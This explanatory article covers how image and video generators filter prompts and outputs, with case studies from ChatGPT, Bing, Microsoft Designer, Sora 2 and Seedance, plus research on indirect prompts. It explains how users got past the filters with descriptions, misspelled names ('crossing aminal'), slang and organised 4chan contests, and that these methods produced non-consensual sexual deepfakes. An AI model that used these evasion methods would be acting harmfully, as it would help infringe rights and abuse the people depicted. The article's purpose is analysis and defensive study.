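# What keyword and classifier filters reveal about the limits of behavioural guardrails

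## What are these filters, and where do they act?

Image generators are AI systems that turn a written request (a prompt) into a picture. OpenAI builds one into ChatGPT and sold earlier versions as DALL·E. Google sells one called Imagen, and other firms have their own. The companies train these models on huge collections of images, many from the public internet, which is full of cartoon characters, film stars and the work of living painters. The models learn to reproduce much of this material. Rights holders and celebrities object, so the companies put filters around the model to screen both the prompts and the resulting pictures.

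Developers also use similar filters against more serious harms. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a single monitoring model that blocks sexual and violent pictures as well as diagrams that might help a novice make a biological toxin. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks and safeguards.) How well filters block cartoon characters is therefore of some interest outside copyright law, since anyone can test them and the stakes are low.

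These filters are behavioural guardrails, which restrict what a system returns without removing any of the underlying model's abilities. The alternative is to remove the ability itself from the model, which is harder.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user types "draw Mario", meaning the Nintendo character, into a commercial service. No provider fully documents how its checks fit together, and their order varies, but the providers' documents together describe six places where the request can fail.

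The filter that needs the least computation is a blocklist, a list of words or names whose presence in a prompt or output triggers a refusal. Comparing strings of letters takes almost no computing power, but it ignores meaning. If "Mario" is on the list, the list on its own blocks a portrait of somebody's uncle Mario as well as one of the video game plumber, and lets "Maroi" through. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes blocklists "across a variety of categories", which the company compiled from its experience with DALL·E 2, its own testing and early users' results. OpenAI kept a separate blocklist for the names of living artists.

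The next kind of filter is a classifier, a trained model that scores a prompt, an output or both for forbidden content and blocks anything above a threshold. (A blocklist or classifier that looks for one category of content, such as named characters, is a narrow filter.) A prompt classifier processes the whole sentence, so it can in principle separate the uncle from the plumber. But it has only the text, so its score is a prediction about a picture that does not exist yet, and it can flag harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. When OpenAI was building a detector for racy images, it first labelled its training images by whether their prompts looked unsafe, then found that the labels were unreliable because unsafe-looking prompts could produce safe pictures. Testers of early versions also found that harmless words could stand in for forbidden ones; the card's example is "red liquid" for blood.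 A small classifier is cheap to run, and OpenAI offers developers a general one for text and images free of charge, according to its *Moderation* guide. The newest systems use a large language model as the classifier, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which presumably costs more per request.

Some services then use prompt rewriting, which replaces the user's prompt with a model-written version meant to comply with policy before generation. For DALL·E 3, ChatGPT did the rewriting, and its instructions included removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects generically. A request for LeBron James as a jockey reached the image model as a request for "a professional basketball player as a jockey". "Draw Mario" might become a request for a cheerful cartoon plumber, though the image model may still draw Mario. Rewriting works only on text, and it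 requires a call to a language model, which makes the user wait longer. OpenAI tried a second rewriting pass to produce more varied depictions of people, and its internal score rose from 64.0 to 75.3 when GPT-4 did the rewriting. It launched without the second pass, citing latency among its reasons.

The order of these steps also matters. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's image models through its Azure cloud, lists prompt rewriting before content filtering, so the filter may be scoring words the user never wrote. For DALL·E 3 requests, Microsoft returned the revised prompt to the developer, who could see what had changed.

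The fourth place is the model's own trained refusal. In ChatGPT, the chat model reads the message and decides whether to call the image generator. It can use the earlier conversation, but there is still no picture to check. This adds almost no computation, because the chat model has to read the message anyway. For developers using its Gemini models, Google distinguishes this kind of refusal from a filter block. A model that declines usually returns ordinary text saying so, while a filter returns a reason code. In a newer variant of trained refusal, the model steers the request towards something harmless. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to do this. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 6.7% of the pictures from that mode broke policy before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

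The fifth stage is the first at which there is a picture to inspect. An output classifier examines the image, so it can catch Mario however the user asked for him, provided that it recognises him. (Some classifiers, called exchange classifiers, judge the output together with the prompt, but they matter more for weapons than for characters like Mario.) Output classifiers can miss small details. OpenAI kept a set of 64 difficult racy images, a substantial number of which had only a small offensive region, and its baseline classifier caught 1.6% of them. Better training data, which included pictures with offending patches pasted in, and a check of three overlapping crops of each image raised that to 78.1%. A Mario on a T-shirt in the background poses much the same problem. Blocking a request at this stage is also expensive, because the provider has already paid to generate the image. Google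 does not charge customers for blocked images, according to its *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. Video costs even more. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator that the company has since withdrawn, describes scans of frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts.

The last safeguard is enforcement against the account. A reviewer who looks at a user's history can notice forty near-identical attempts that each looked innocent alone. For Sora, OpenAI combined user reports, automated detection and human review, and applied penalties. For its image models, it mentions suspending accounts over repeated biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, organisations may also have to verify their identity before using the models. All of these measures take staff time, and penalties are applied after the image has been generated.

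### Most of the filtering happens to the prompt

For characters and styles, most of the measures that providers describe act on words, so the common name "output filter" is misleading. Of the five safeguards that the DALL·E 3 card describes adding around the model, four handled text and one handled images. For copyright, the card's remedy is "transforming and refusing certain text inputs", though OpenAI concedes that it cannot anticipate every permutation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the successor to DALL·E 3, describes a refusal triggered when a user tries to get a picture in the style of a living artist. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a system meant to "detect and stop" prompts for music that imitates living artists. Google's list for Imagen is more balanced, since thirteen of its fourteen filter categories check the prompt and ten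 check the image. Its category for "third-party content" checks both.

How much a filter catches depends on whether it checks the prompt or the image. For Images 2.0, OpenAI took 685 pictures that its grader had judged to violate policy and checked which layer would have stopped each one. The prompt layer caught 77.2% and the image layer 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 pictures. If the layers had failed independently, about 2.9% would have escaped both. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the layers tended slightly to miss the same pictures. In thinking mode the prompt layer caught only 47.8%, presumably because the model had already neutralised the obviously bad requests. None of these figures concerns characters, but they suggest that a service that filters only prompts misses many violations.

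### Why add a filter after training?

By the time a company sells a model, the model has already learned the content. OpenAI found that an early DALL·E 3 would sometimes produce a recognisable public figure in response to "a famous pop-star", even though the prompt named no one. OpenAI did filter the most explicit sexual and violent material out of the training data, but filtering has side effects. The company loosened its broad data filters for DALL·E 3 partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of images of women. Removing every picture of every protected character would be a much larger job, and it would have to continue because new characters appear every week.

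Filters are also easy to adjust, and providers treat them as settings. OpenAI gives developers who use its image models a moderation parameter with two values, "auto" and "low". Google's rules for its video generator Veo block photorealistic images of prominent people but refer to an allowlist of approved projects. An allowlist makes sense only if the model can already depict these people and the filter is blocking the output. Providers can change policy just as easily. DALL·E 3's safeguards aimed to prevent any image of a public figure, whereas its 2025 successor allowed adult public figures and let them opt out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a blog post by OpenAI's lead on model behaviour, writing as reservoirsamples, described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas".

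The drawback of this convenience is that the protection depends entirely on the filter being there. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony AI report testing three image models with openly downloadable weights on their own machines, without any provider's filters. The models refused nothing. The researchers add that guardrails do not change the fact that a model was trained on protected material.

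The boundary of this category is debatable. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts protections by what they control. It groups prompt screening with "unlearning", which edits a concept out of a trained model, because both constrain what the model generates. The definition used here excludes unlearning, at least to the extent that it works, because unlearning aims to remove the model's ability to generate the concept.

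### Two kinds of error

A filter can fail in two ways. A miss is a forbidden request or output that the filter lets through. A false positive is a permitted request or output that the filter blocks. Two further measures describe the service as a whole. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a system declines to answer, and the occurrence rate is the share of all requests that end in an output containing the protected content. Hoag and colleagues write them as follows, for N prompts that yield M images:

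refusal rate = (1/N) × Σ B(Pᵢ)

occurrence rate = (1/N) × Σ D(Iⱼ)

B is 1 if the service refused prompt Pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if image Iⱼ contains recognisable protected content. Both sums are divided by the number of prompts, including refused ones. A service can therefore lower its occurrence rate by refusing more prompts, with no change to the model.

An invented example shows how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Of 100 requests, 20 ask for a protected character and 80 do not. A classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1. In this example, the model draws the character whenever one of the 20 gets past the classifier, and never otherwise.

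| Block at a score of | Forbidden requests blocked | Misses | False positives | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 10 | 10 | 1 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.5 or more | 16 | 4 | 6 | 22% | 4% |
| 0.2 or more | 19 | 1 | 24 | 43% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 prevents six misses but adds five false positives, a trade many companies would accept. Lowering it again to 0.2 prevents three more misses but adds eighteen false positives. Over half of the refused requests are then not forbidden, which can't be seen from the refusal rate alone. In real traffic, forbidden requests are probably much rarer than one in five, so an even larger share of refusals would be mistaken. If one request in a hundred were forbidden, a threshold of 0.5 would correctly block 8 out of every 1,000 requests and block about 74 by mistake.

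This trade-off occurs in real systems. OpenAI compared its 2025 image generator with and without the chat model's refusals on conversations from human red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards in order to measure them). Turning the refusals on raised the score for avoiding unsafe output from 0.955 to 0.971, but lowered the score for not refusing permitted requests from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, the same change moved both scores by only 0.003. Red-teamers' requests fall close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden, where a stricter filter is most likely to refuse permitted requests.

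Companies sometimes choose which kind of error a filter makes more often. OpenAI tuned the classifier that detects photorealistic children in uploaded photos to label doubtful cases "child". It identified 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults correctly. That trade-off seems right for child safety. The case for it is weaker with copyrighted characters such as Mario, because users would complain if a service blocked a fifth of legitimate requests for plumbers.

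A better classifier can reduce the tradeoff between catching more unwanted content and wrongly flagging harmless content, but not eliminate it. OpenAI cut the false positive rate of its racy-image detector from 22.3% to 10.4% on one test set, mostly by cleaning up the training data, while the share of racy images it caught barely changed (88.9% to 88.1%).

### What providers disclose

Very little of this is about characters. The DALL·E 3 card from 2023 remains unusually informative. For 500 real user prompts likely to produce public figures, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image component refused another 29.0%, a total of 62.8%, while about 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure. OpenAI's later documents give no comparable figures for characters such as Mario. The Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, reports results for nine categories, including sexual content and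 self-harm, but none covers characters or artistic style. The two image cards from 2026 also give no overall false positive rate, which readers could estimate from both the GPT-4o addendum and the Sora 2 card.

Google says almost nothing about the relevant filter beyond its name. It describes the third-party content category only as "Guardrails related to third-party content", and it withholds the confidence scores of some internal filters. Its standard message for a blocked prompt includes the advice "Try rephrasing the prompt."

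No provider's documentation lists the blocked names or the score thresholds for fictional characters. Outsiders have to infer them from refusals and error codes, and Hoag and colleagues note that the exact mechanism behind any single refusal is not observable. When a service declines to draw Mario, a developer can sometimes tell whether the prompt or the picture triggered the filter, but not which word did it or how close the score was to the threshold.

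## What happened when services blocked the names of characters and celebrities?

Most of what outsiders know about these filters comes from people who tried to get past them. Rewording a prompt was often enough with ChatGPT, Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, seems to have done better in 2026 with its video generator Seedance, although it took more than five months and a lot of pressure from Hollywood.

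### ChatGPT and Bing, January 2024

Around the start of 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft both offered the same image model, DALL·E 3, under different rules. For *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, published by Tom's Hardware in January 2024, the journalist Avram Piltch gave the same requests to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator and four other services. ChatGPT refused when he asked for Mickey Mouse, Bugs Bunny or Darth Vader by name, and offered to draw an original character instead. The other five services drew all three.

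Bing and ChatGPT shared an image model, so the difference almost certainly came from the safeguards each company had added. A Microsoft spokesperson told Piltch that living artists, celebrities and organisations could ask the company to limit images associated with their names. Bing apparently accepted a name in prompts until someone made such a request.

Piltch then left the names out. ChatGPT and Bing both produced Mario for "video game plumber" and Sonic for "video game hedgehog", and neither produced the Star Wars character Boba Fett for "outer space bounty hunter". ChatGPT's stricter rule made no visible difference on these three prompts. It may have helped with a vaguer one, "animated toys". Bing's pictures for that prompt included R2-D2, while ChatGPT's toys stayed generic over repeated attempts. ChatGPT rewrote prompts before passing them on, which could explain the difference.

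Leaving out the name defeated a second rule. ChatGPT refused Piltch's request for a picture of Peter Pan smoking, on the grounds that it could not show fictional characters, especially those aimed at children, doing such things. When he asked for a video game plumber smoking, he got Mario with a pipe. Applying the rule depended on identifying the character in advance, which ChatGPT apparently did not do without a name.

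Microsoft's own products were inconsistent too. Copilot, its chat assistant, showed Piltch a message saying that drawing Mickey Mouse with a cigarette was against its ethical guidelines, directly above four pictures of Mickey Mouse smoking. The chat model's refusal evidently did not stop the image generator. Meta's generator rejected a request for Mickey Mouse smoking cigarettes but accepted the same request in slang. Piltch guessed that each service was checking prompts against a list of banned words.

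One journalist ran these tests, and image generators give different results each time. Bing sometimes rejected a prompt as unsafe and then accepted the same words on another try. So the tests show that a description could get round a block on names, but not how often it would.

### Microsoft Designer, January 2024

Later the same month, the same weakness caused serious harm to a real person. AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, made without her consent, spread widely on Twitter. The technology news site 404 Media traced them to the internet forum 4chan and a Telegram channel, where people were using Microsoft's image generator Designer to make such images. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* later recounted that they had got past Designer's filter with altered names and indirect wording.

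Microsoft told 404 Media that it was investigating and would take "appropriate action", and by the following week it had added protections to Designer, according to the site's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. In its statement, the company mentioned content filtering, monitoring and abuse detection in general terms and warned that people who repeatedly broke the rules might lose access, but it did not say what it would change. The pictures had already spread worldwide before Microsoft added the protections, which could only prevent new ones.

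Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) traced the images to a challenge among 4chan users, citing findings by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. For weeks, the users had held daily competitions to find words and phrases that would get past the filters on popular image generators, including Designer and DALL·E. They wanted to make sexual images of prominent women, including singers and politicians.

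A contest like this weakens a blocklist because players learn from every refusal, and once one of them finds a phrase that works, all the others can use it immediately. The provider may learn of the phrase only when a picture made with it appears in public. Contests probably weaken account penalties too. Microsoft could suspend one person for forty failed attempts, but when those attempts are spread across forty people, each looks much like an ordinary user who phrased something badly.

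### Sora 2, September 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI launched Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, with an app for sharing its videos. At first, users could generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*, owners could not exclude all their works at once and had to file individual requests. Users soon filled the app with videos such as Pikachu shoplifting and SpongeBob at a Nazi rally. Disney wrote to OpenAI that it did not have to opt out to keep its rights.

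Within days OpenAI reversed the rule. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", under a system close to opt-in. He also warned that some videos would get through the new filters and that OpenAI would need several rounds of adjustment. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, still called for "immediate and decisive action".

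Eight days after Sora 2 launched, users were complaining that they could hardly generate anything. For 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, a reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris and got a notice that the content "may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content". Sora 2 also refused Steamboat Willie (the earliest Mickey Mouse) and Winnie the Pooh. All three characters are in the public domain in the United States.

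The characters in these false positives each have an old version that is free to use and later film versions that a studio owns. A blocklist cannot distinguish A. A. Milne's Winnie the Pooh from Disney's, and a classifier trained on pictures of Disney's bear might have trouble too. But a service can separate the versions at least some of the time. In Piltch's test nearly two years earlier, ChatGPT agreed to draw Peter Pan, who is also in the public domain, and did not draw Disney's version.

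Protected material was still getting through. TheWrap's reporter generated a dancing Godzilla and a chase with Star Wars TIE fighters after the new guardrails were in place, and Warner Bros. Discovery told OpenAI that characters from *Rick and Morty* were on the platform. Some weeks after the launch, 404 Media tested the filter more deliberately. Sora 2 refused a request for gameplay from Nintendo's *Animal Crossing*, but when the tester asked for a game called "crossing aminal", it accurately recreated one of the games in the series. It also refused the cartoon *American Dad* by name, but a description of the father's suit and chin, his children and a grey alien produced a clip that looked as if it came from the show, with recognisable voices.

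A scrambled name also worked for a real person, the political streamer Hasan Piker, although less well. The man in the video had similar hair, glasses and voice, but did not look exactly like him.

404 Media noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how the company was moderating Sora 2. The pattern of refusals and successes was much like what a filter based on names alone would produce. But OpenAI also scanned the finished videos, so those scans either did not check for *American Dad* or failed to detect it.

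Sora 2 was therefore blocking Dracula while letting *American Dad* through. A name filter's two kinds of error have separate causes, whereas adjusting a classifier's threshold typically reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Adding "Dracula" to the list blocks a permitted character but does not stop a user who describes a protected one without naming it. A provider can keep lengthening such a list and annoy more customers without stopping the people who are trying to get round it.

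Those people also treated the filter as a game, as the 4chan users had, though mostly with less vicious aims. On a Reddit forum about Sora, users posted videos that had got past the filter, along with the prompts that produced them. Sora's recommendation feed was still showing clips of dead musicians and of the basketball player Kobe Bryant rapping. OpenAI did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

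OpenAI agreed to license more than 200 characters from Disney for AI video, so that it could permit them instead of blocking them. Disney was also to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. On 24 March 2026, before anyone could find out how good the filter might have become, OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing Sora, and the Disney agreement ended too. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands, according to *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), which also reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January.

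Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI was simplifying its range of products, and a spokesperson told Engadget, for *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, that demand for computing power was growing. OpenAI did not give copyright as a reason. There is no good evidence on whether the refusals contributed to the fall in downloads. Users had complained loudly about the refusals, but many novelty apps lose their users within a few months.

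### Seedance, February to August 2026

In February 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, and a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt went viral almost at once. Ruairi Robinson, the filmmaker who posted it, wrote that it had taken a two-line prompt. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of launching a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement", as Mann (2026) reported in *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was taking steps to strengthen its "current safeguards", according to Screen Daily.

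Studios put pressure on ByteDance faster than they had on OpenAI over Sora. Most had pressed OpenAI quietly, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*, but Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance and Netflix all sent ByteDance legal letters. On 20 February the MPA sent a cease-and-desist letter with examples of infringing videos. The MPA complained that after one week social media was "replete with videos" containing copies of its members' characters, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

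Two US senators then called on the company to shut the model down. *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, from Senator Blackburn's office, cites a user's claim that Seedance copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents.

ByteDance had a commercial reason to take the letters seriously, because it wanted to sell Seedance 2.0 in the United States. EMARKETER's *ByteDance delays Seedance 2.0’s global rollout amid Hollywood IP pushback* reports that the company had planned to launch it outside China in mid-March, as an app and as a service for businesses, and postponed the launch after the letters arrived. A company that mainly wanted to serve Chinese users might have been able to wait out an American trade association.

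The wider rollout in the spring brought new safeguards. ByteDance's video editor CapCut blocked users from uploading pictures of real faces or copyrighted characters, and the model put an invisible watermark on its output, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A watermark helps people identify an AI video afterwards but does not prevent anyone from making it. Misspelling a name does not get round the upload check, but the check has no effect on a user who types a description and uploads nothing.

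Descriptions still worked to some extent. The Next Web (2026) reported on 31 March that "creative prompting" could still get past the filters and produce "likeness-adjacent" characters, meaning ones that evoked a real person or a copyrighted figure. This seems similar to 404 Media's version of Hasan Piker, which was close enough for viewers to see who was intended but was not an exact copy. Such a resemblance may be an improvement on a perfect copy of Tom Cruise, but it would probably not satisfy a rights holder.

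The DeepLearning.AI article attributes the upload check to CapCut, but customers could also reach Seedance 2.0 through ByteDance's developer interfaces and outside companies such as Higgsfield.ai. If only CapCut ran the check, it would not have applied to customers using those other routes. Similarly, in 2024, people who could not generate Mickey Mouse with ChatGPT could do so with Bing.

ByteDance released the next version, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July. Users could now include up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material in a single request, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). That gave them many more ways to supply a character without typing its name, which could have made the filter less effective.

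In August, however, the Hollywood trade publication Deadline reported early evidence that Seedance 2.5 was blocking such material. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a brief of Deadline's exclusive, describes the model as "successfully blocking efforts to steal Hollywood intellectual property". The blocked material included deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt, according to the headline of a Russian report on the same research, PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*. Requests for those deepfakes had made the previous version notorious.

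On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding covering ByteDance's image and video models on services including TikTok, CapCut and the AI art site Dreamina (MLex, *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property*, 2026). Rivkin described months of "constructive engagement" and a shared determination to "further fortify those guardrails", though Knapp (2026) noted in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the parties did not readily share specific details. The MPA credited ByteDance with taking its feedback (TechNode, *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute*, 2026).

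The MPA's change of tone is some evidence that Seedance's guardrails had improved. Its members own the characters, and six months earlier it had been collecting examples of Seedance's failures for a legal letter. If Seedance 2.5 had still been generating Star Wars scenes on request, the association would have had little reason to praise its guardrails. But the MPA is now party to an agreement with ByteDance and has some interest in presenting that agreement as a success.

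The extent of the improvement is less clear, because WorldPing's brief does not give the number of requests or mention whether the researchers tried misspellings or descriptions. A filter that blocks "Tom Cruise fights Brad Pitt" can still miss a paragraph describing two unnamed film stars on a rooftop. The brief also does not report false positives. A service could do very well in such a test by refusing every request involving a caped hero, but its users would be as frustrated as Sora's were.

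### Why did Seedance improve?

My best guess would be time, but a guess of this sort needs some support from the dates.

Microsoft and OpenAI each changed their filters within about a week of the first bad headlines. In a week, a company can add names and phrases to a list or lower a threshold, but it would struggle to build a new classifier, test it and retrain a model. Testers' findings on Sora 2 are consistent with a hurried fix of this kind, because the filter blocked the titles that had caused complaints but missed simple variations on them. ByteDance had five and a half months between launching Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.5, and could build its new safeguards into a new product.

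ByteDance also had help from the studios, which know their own characters better than any AI company does and can supply examples and report failures. In the Designer case, the organised effort was against the filter. 4chan users pooled what they had learned, and Microsoft found out from the press.

Nobody outside the two organisations can say what ByteDance changed. It may have improved the checks on prompts or finished videos, or trained the model to refuse. It could also have removed some of the studios' material from the training data, in which case part of the improvement would not come from a filter.

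404 Media claimed that OpenAI could not fix Sora 2's copyright problem because the model had learned from copyrighted videos. As a prediction about what users can obtain, this looks too pessimistic after Seedance 2.5, at least for direct requests. 404 Media acknowledged that OpenAI might one day stop people from generating *Family Guy*, with a longer list of banned phrases and more checking of finished videos. But it argued that the episodes would still be in the training data, however good the filter became.

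## Why does a description produce a character whose name is blocked?

An image generator uses a text encoder to convert a prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. The generator then starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the embeddings towards a particular picture. Any prompt with suitable embeddings can produce an image of Mario, so a blocklist that contains only "Mario" does not stop "videogame, plumber".

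### How "plumber" comes to mean Mario

Text encoders learn these links from captions. CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion XL and other older image models, learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on a newer image model. Training pushed the embedding of each image towards the embedding of its caption. Many pictures of Mario presumably have captions that include his name and words such as "plumber" or "videogame", so those words end up with embeddings near that of his name. The image generator also trains on captioned pictures, and learns to draw the red cap for either his name or the description. "Plumber" also appears in captions for photographs of people mending sinks, but few of those captions mention video games.

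*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this effect. It uses the term "indirect anchor" for a word or description that makes a model produce a character without naming it. The study tested 50 well-known characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries on four openly available image models, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and a video generator. Companies have since replaced all six with better models. Most of the detailed results concern one of the open models, Playground v2.5. The study used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to check whether each picture contained a recognisable copyrighted character. GPT-4V matched the majority view of six human annotators on 82.5% of 200 test images, so differences of one or two characters mean little.

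Given only a name, Playground produced about 60% of the characters. Given a 60-word description that left out the name, it produced about 48%.

The researchers then looked for shorter anchors. For each character, GPT-4 supplied 50 candidate keywords, which they ranked in two main ways. The first ranking used the image model's own text encoder, written g, to compare each word w with the character's name C:

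similarity(w) = g(C) · g(w) / (‖g(C)‖ ‖g(w)‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

The second ranking needed no encoder:

co-occurrence(w) = number of documents that contain both C and w

Luxi He and colleagues counted the words that appear alongside characters' names in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, and in three collections of ordinary text. The keywords chosen from LAION were usually the most effective. Prompts with five of them produced an average of 19.7 out of 50 characters over three runs, compared with 21.0 for prompts with a description. Prompts with twenty keywords produced more characters than the description did.

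Captions worked better than ordinary text in this test, which supports the explanation from training data. "Plumber" seems to work because it appears alongside pictures of Mario, and less because people mention the two together in prose. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody retrained a model without those captions to see whether the link disappeared. Closeness to the name's embedding also mattered. The researchers generated 100 descriptions of each character, and those with embeddings closest to the name's produced 24 characters, compared with 16 for those furthest away.

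Later tests suggest that the near-tie between names and descriptions overstated how well descriptions work. In *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) gave three models a single description of about 50 words for each of the same characters. The models produced about 27% of the characters from descriptions and 56% to 83% from names. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) used ten keywords per character and human raters. Stable Diffusion 2 produced 12% of the characters from keywords, PixArt 32% and Stable Diffusion 3 38%, compared with 66% to 78% from names. Some of the keywords were specific to the character, such as "Wakanda", the fictional country Black Panther rules.

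So a description produces the character perhaps a fifth to a half as often as the name does, at least on these models. That is still often enough for a user who can reword the prompt and try again.

Even a vague description can be an anchor. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that Stable Diffusion XL drew something closer to Mario for "an Italian plumber" than for longer prompts that also listed his hat, shoes and overalls. A filter that looked for detailed descriptions of Mario would block the longer prompts but miss the short one that produced the closer likeness.

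### Rewriting the prompt and steering away from the character

Luxi He and colleagues also tested ways a provider could counter indirect anchors without changing the model. They imitated DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting by giving GPT-4 a version of the instructions that users had extracted from ChatGPT. They combined this with negative prompts, which list what the picture should not contain.

A negative prompt acts inside the generator. At each step the model makes two predictions of the noise to remove, one for the wanted prompt and one for the unwanted prompt. It then combines them:

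combined prediction = ω × prediction(wanted) + (1 − ω) × prediction(unwanted)

The number ω sets the strength of the steering. He and colleagues set it to 3 for Playground, so the model tripled the first prediction and subtracted twice the second. Writing "no Mario" in an ordinary prompt does not have this effect, because the encoder still receives the word "Mario". *Safer Prompts* (2025) cites a request for a man without glasses that produced a man wearing glasses.

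The table shows how many of 50 characters GPT-4V recognised in Playground's pictures when the user asked for each by name. The figures are averages of three runs. The keywords are the top five from each ranking.

| Negative prompt | Name sent unchanged | Name rewritten by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
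| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The character's name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting prompts alone halved the number of characters generated, and the best combination of methods cut it by about 86%. With that combination, the four open image models each still produced between 1.7 and 4.7 characters, and the video generator produced 11.3. Steering away from "copyrighted character" had no effect, presumably because the phrase doesn't describe any particular appearance. Ten good keywords did about as well as the name, as one would expect if the name is just another cue for the character.

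Rewriting often failed by itself because GPT-4 described copyrighted characters despite instructions not to do so, even indirectly. In an example from Chiba-Okabe and Su, it turned "Mario" into an animated plumber with a thick moustache, blue overalls and a red hat with a white "M" on it. A name filter placed after this step would find nothing to block. He et al. counted how many of the top five LAION keywords survived in each rewritten prompt. Failed rewrites contained 0.667 on average and successful ones 0.387. Even the failures typically contained fewer than one, so these keywords can't fully explain why rewriting failed. Closeness to the name also mattered. Out of 100 rewrites per character, the closest to the name in embedding produced 20 characters and the furthest produced 12.

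The pictures stayed faithful to the request by a loose standard. To measure fidelity, He et al. asked a vision model whether each picture showed the character's general type, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The score rose slightly, from 0.75 with no intervention to 0.81 with the best combination of interventions. Chiba-Okabe and Su checked pictures against the whole prompt. When users supplied descriptions, combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts lowered Playground's score from 0.82 to 0.73. These interventions may therefore disappoint a user who specified the mouse's shorts and gloves, though not one who wants any cartoon mouse.

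Stronger steering can also remove the subject from the picture. Sarna and colleagues set ω to 7.5, and when both the prompt and the negative prompt named the character, some images showed only an empty background. The two predictions were probably so similar that little of the subject remained after the subtraction. Their best combinations, which also rewrote the prompt and told the model to be original, cut the rate of recognisable characters to 0–4%.

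### Someone has to work out which character the user means

To put "Mario" in a negative prompt, the system must first identify Mario as the character the user wants. That is easy if the user typed the name, but a blocklist could have handled that case. If the user typed a description, the system must infer the character from it. He et al. supplied the correct name themselves and assumed that a provider could build a system to infer it.

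They tested whether the assumption was reasonable by running two detectors on 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary prompts. One detector asked a language model whether the text resembled any copyrighted character. It caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. The other compared the text's embedding with a database of character descriptions and flagged anything with a similarity above 0.7. It caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 4.4%.

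These are good results for such simple methods, but the task was easier than the real one. The detectors only had to decide whether a prompt referred to some character, not which one. The ordinary prompts came from a general collection, which probably contained few innocent requests that resemble a character's description, such as a request for a plumber. If one request in a hundred were for a protected character, the first detector would correctly flag about 9 in every 1,000 requests and wrongly flag about 33. A wrong flag does less harm here than in a system that refuses requests, because the user still gets a picture, steered away from a character they never wanted.

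A provider with a reliable detector could also refuse the request, so most of the difficulty is in detection. Once the system has identified the character, negative prompts offer a more polite response than a refusal.

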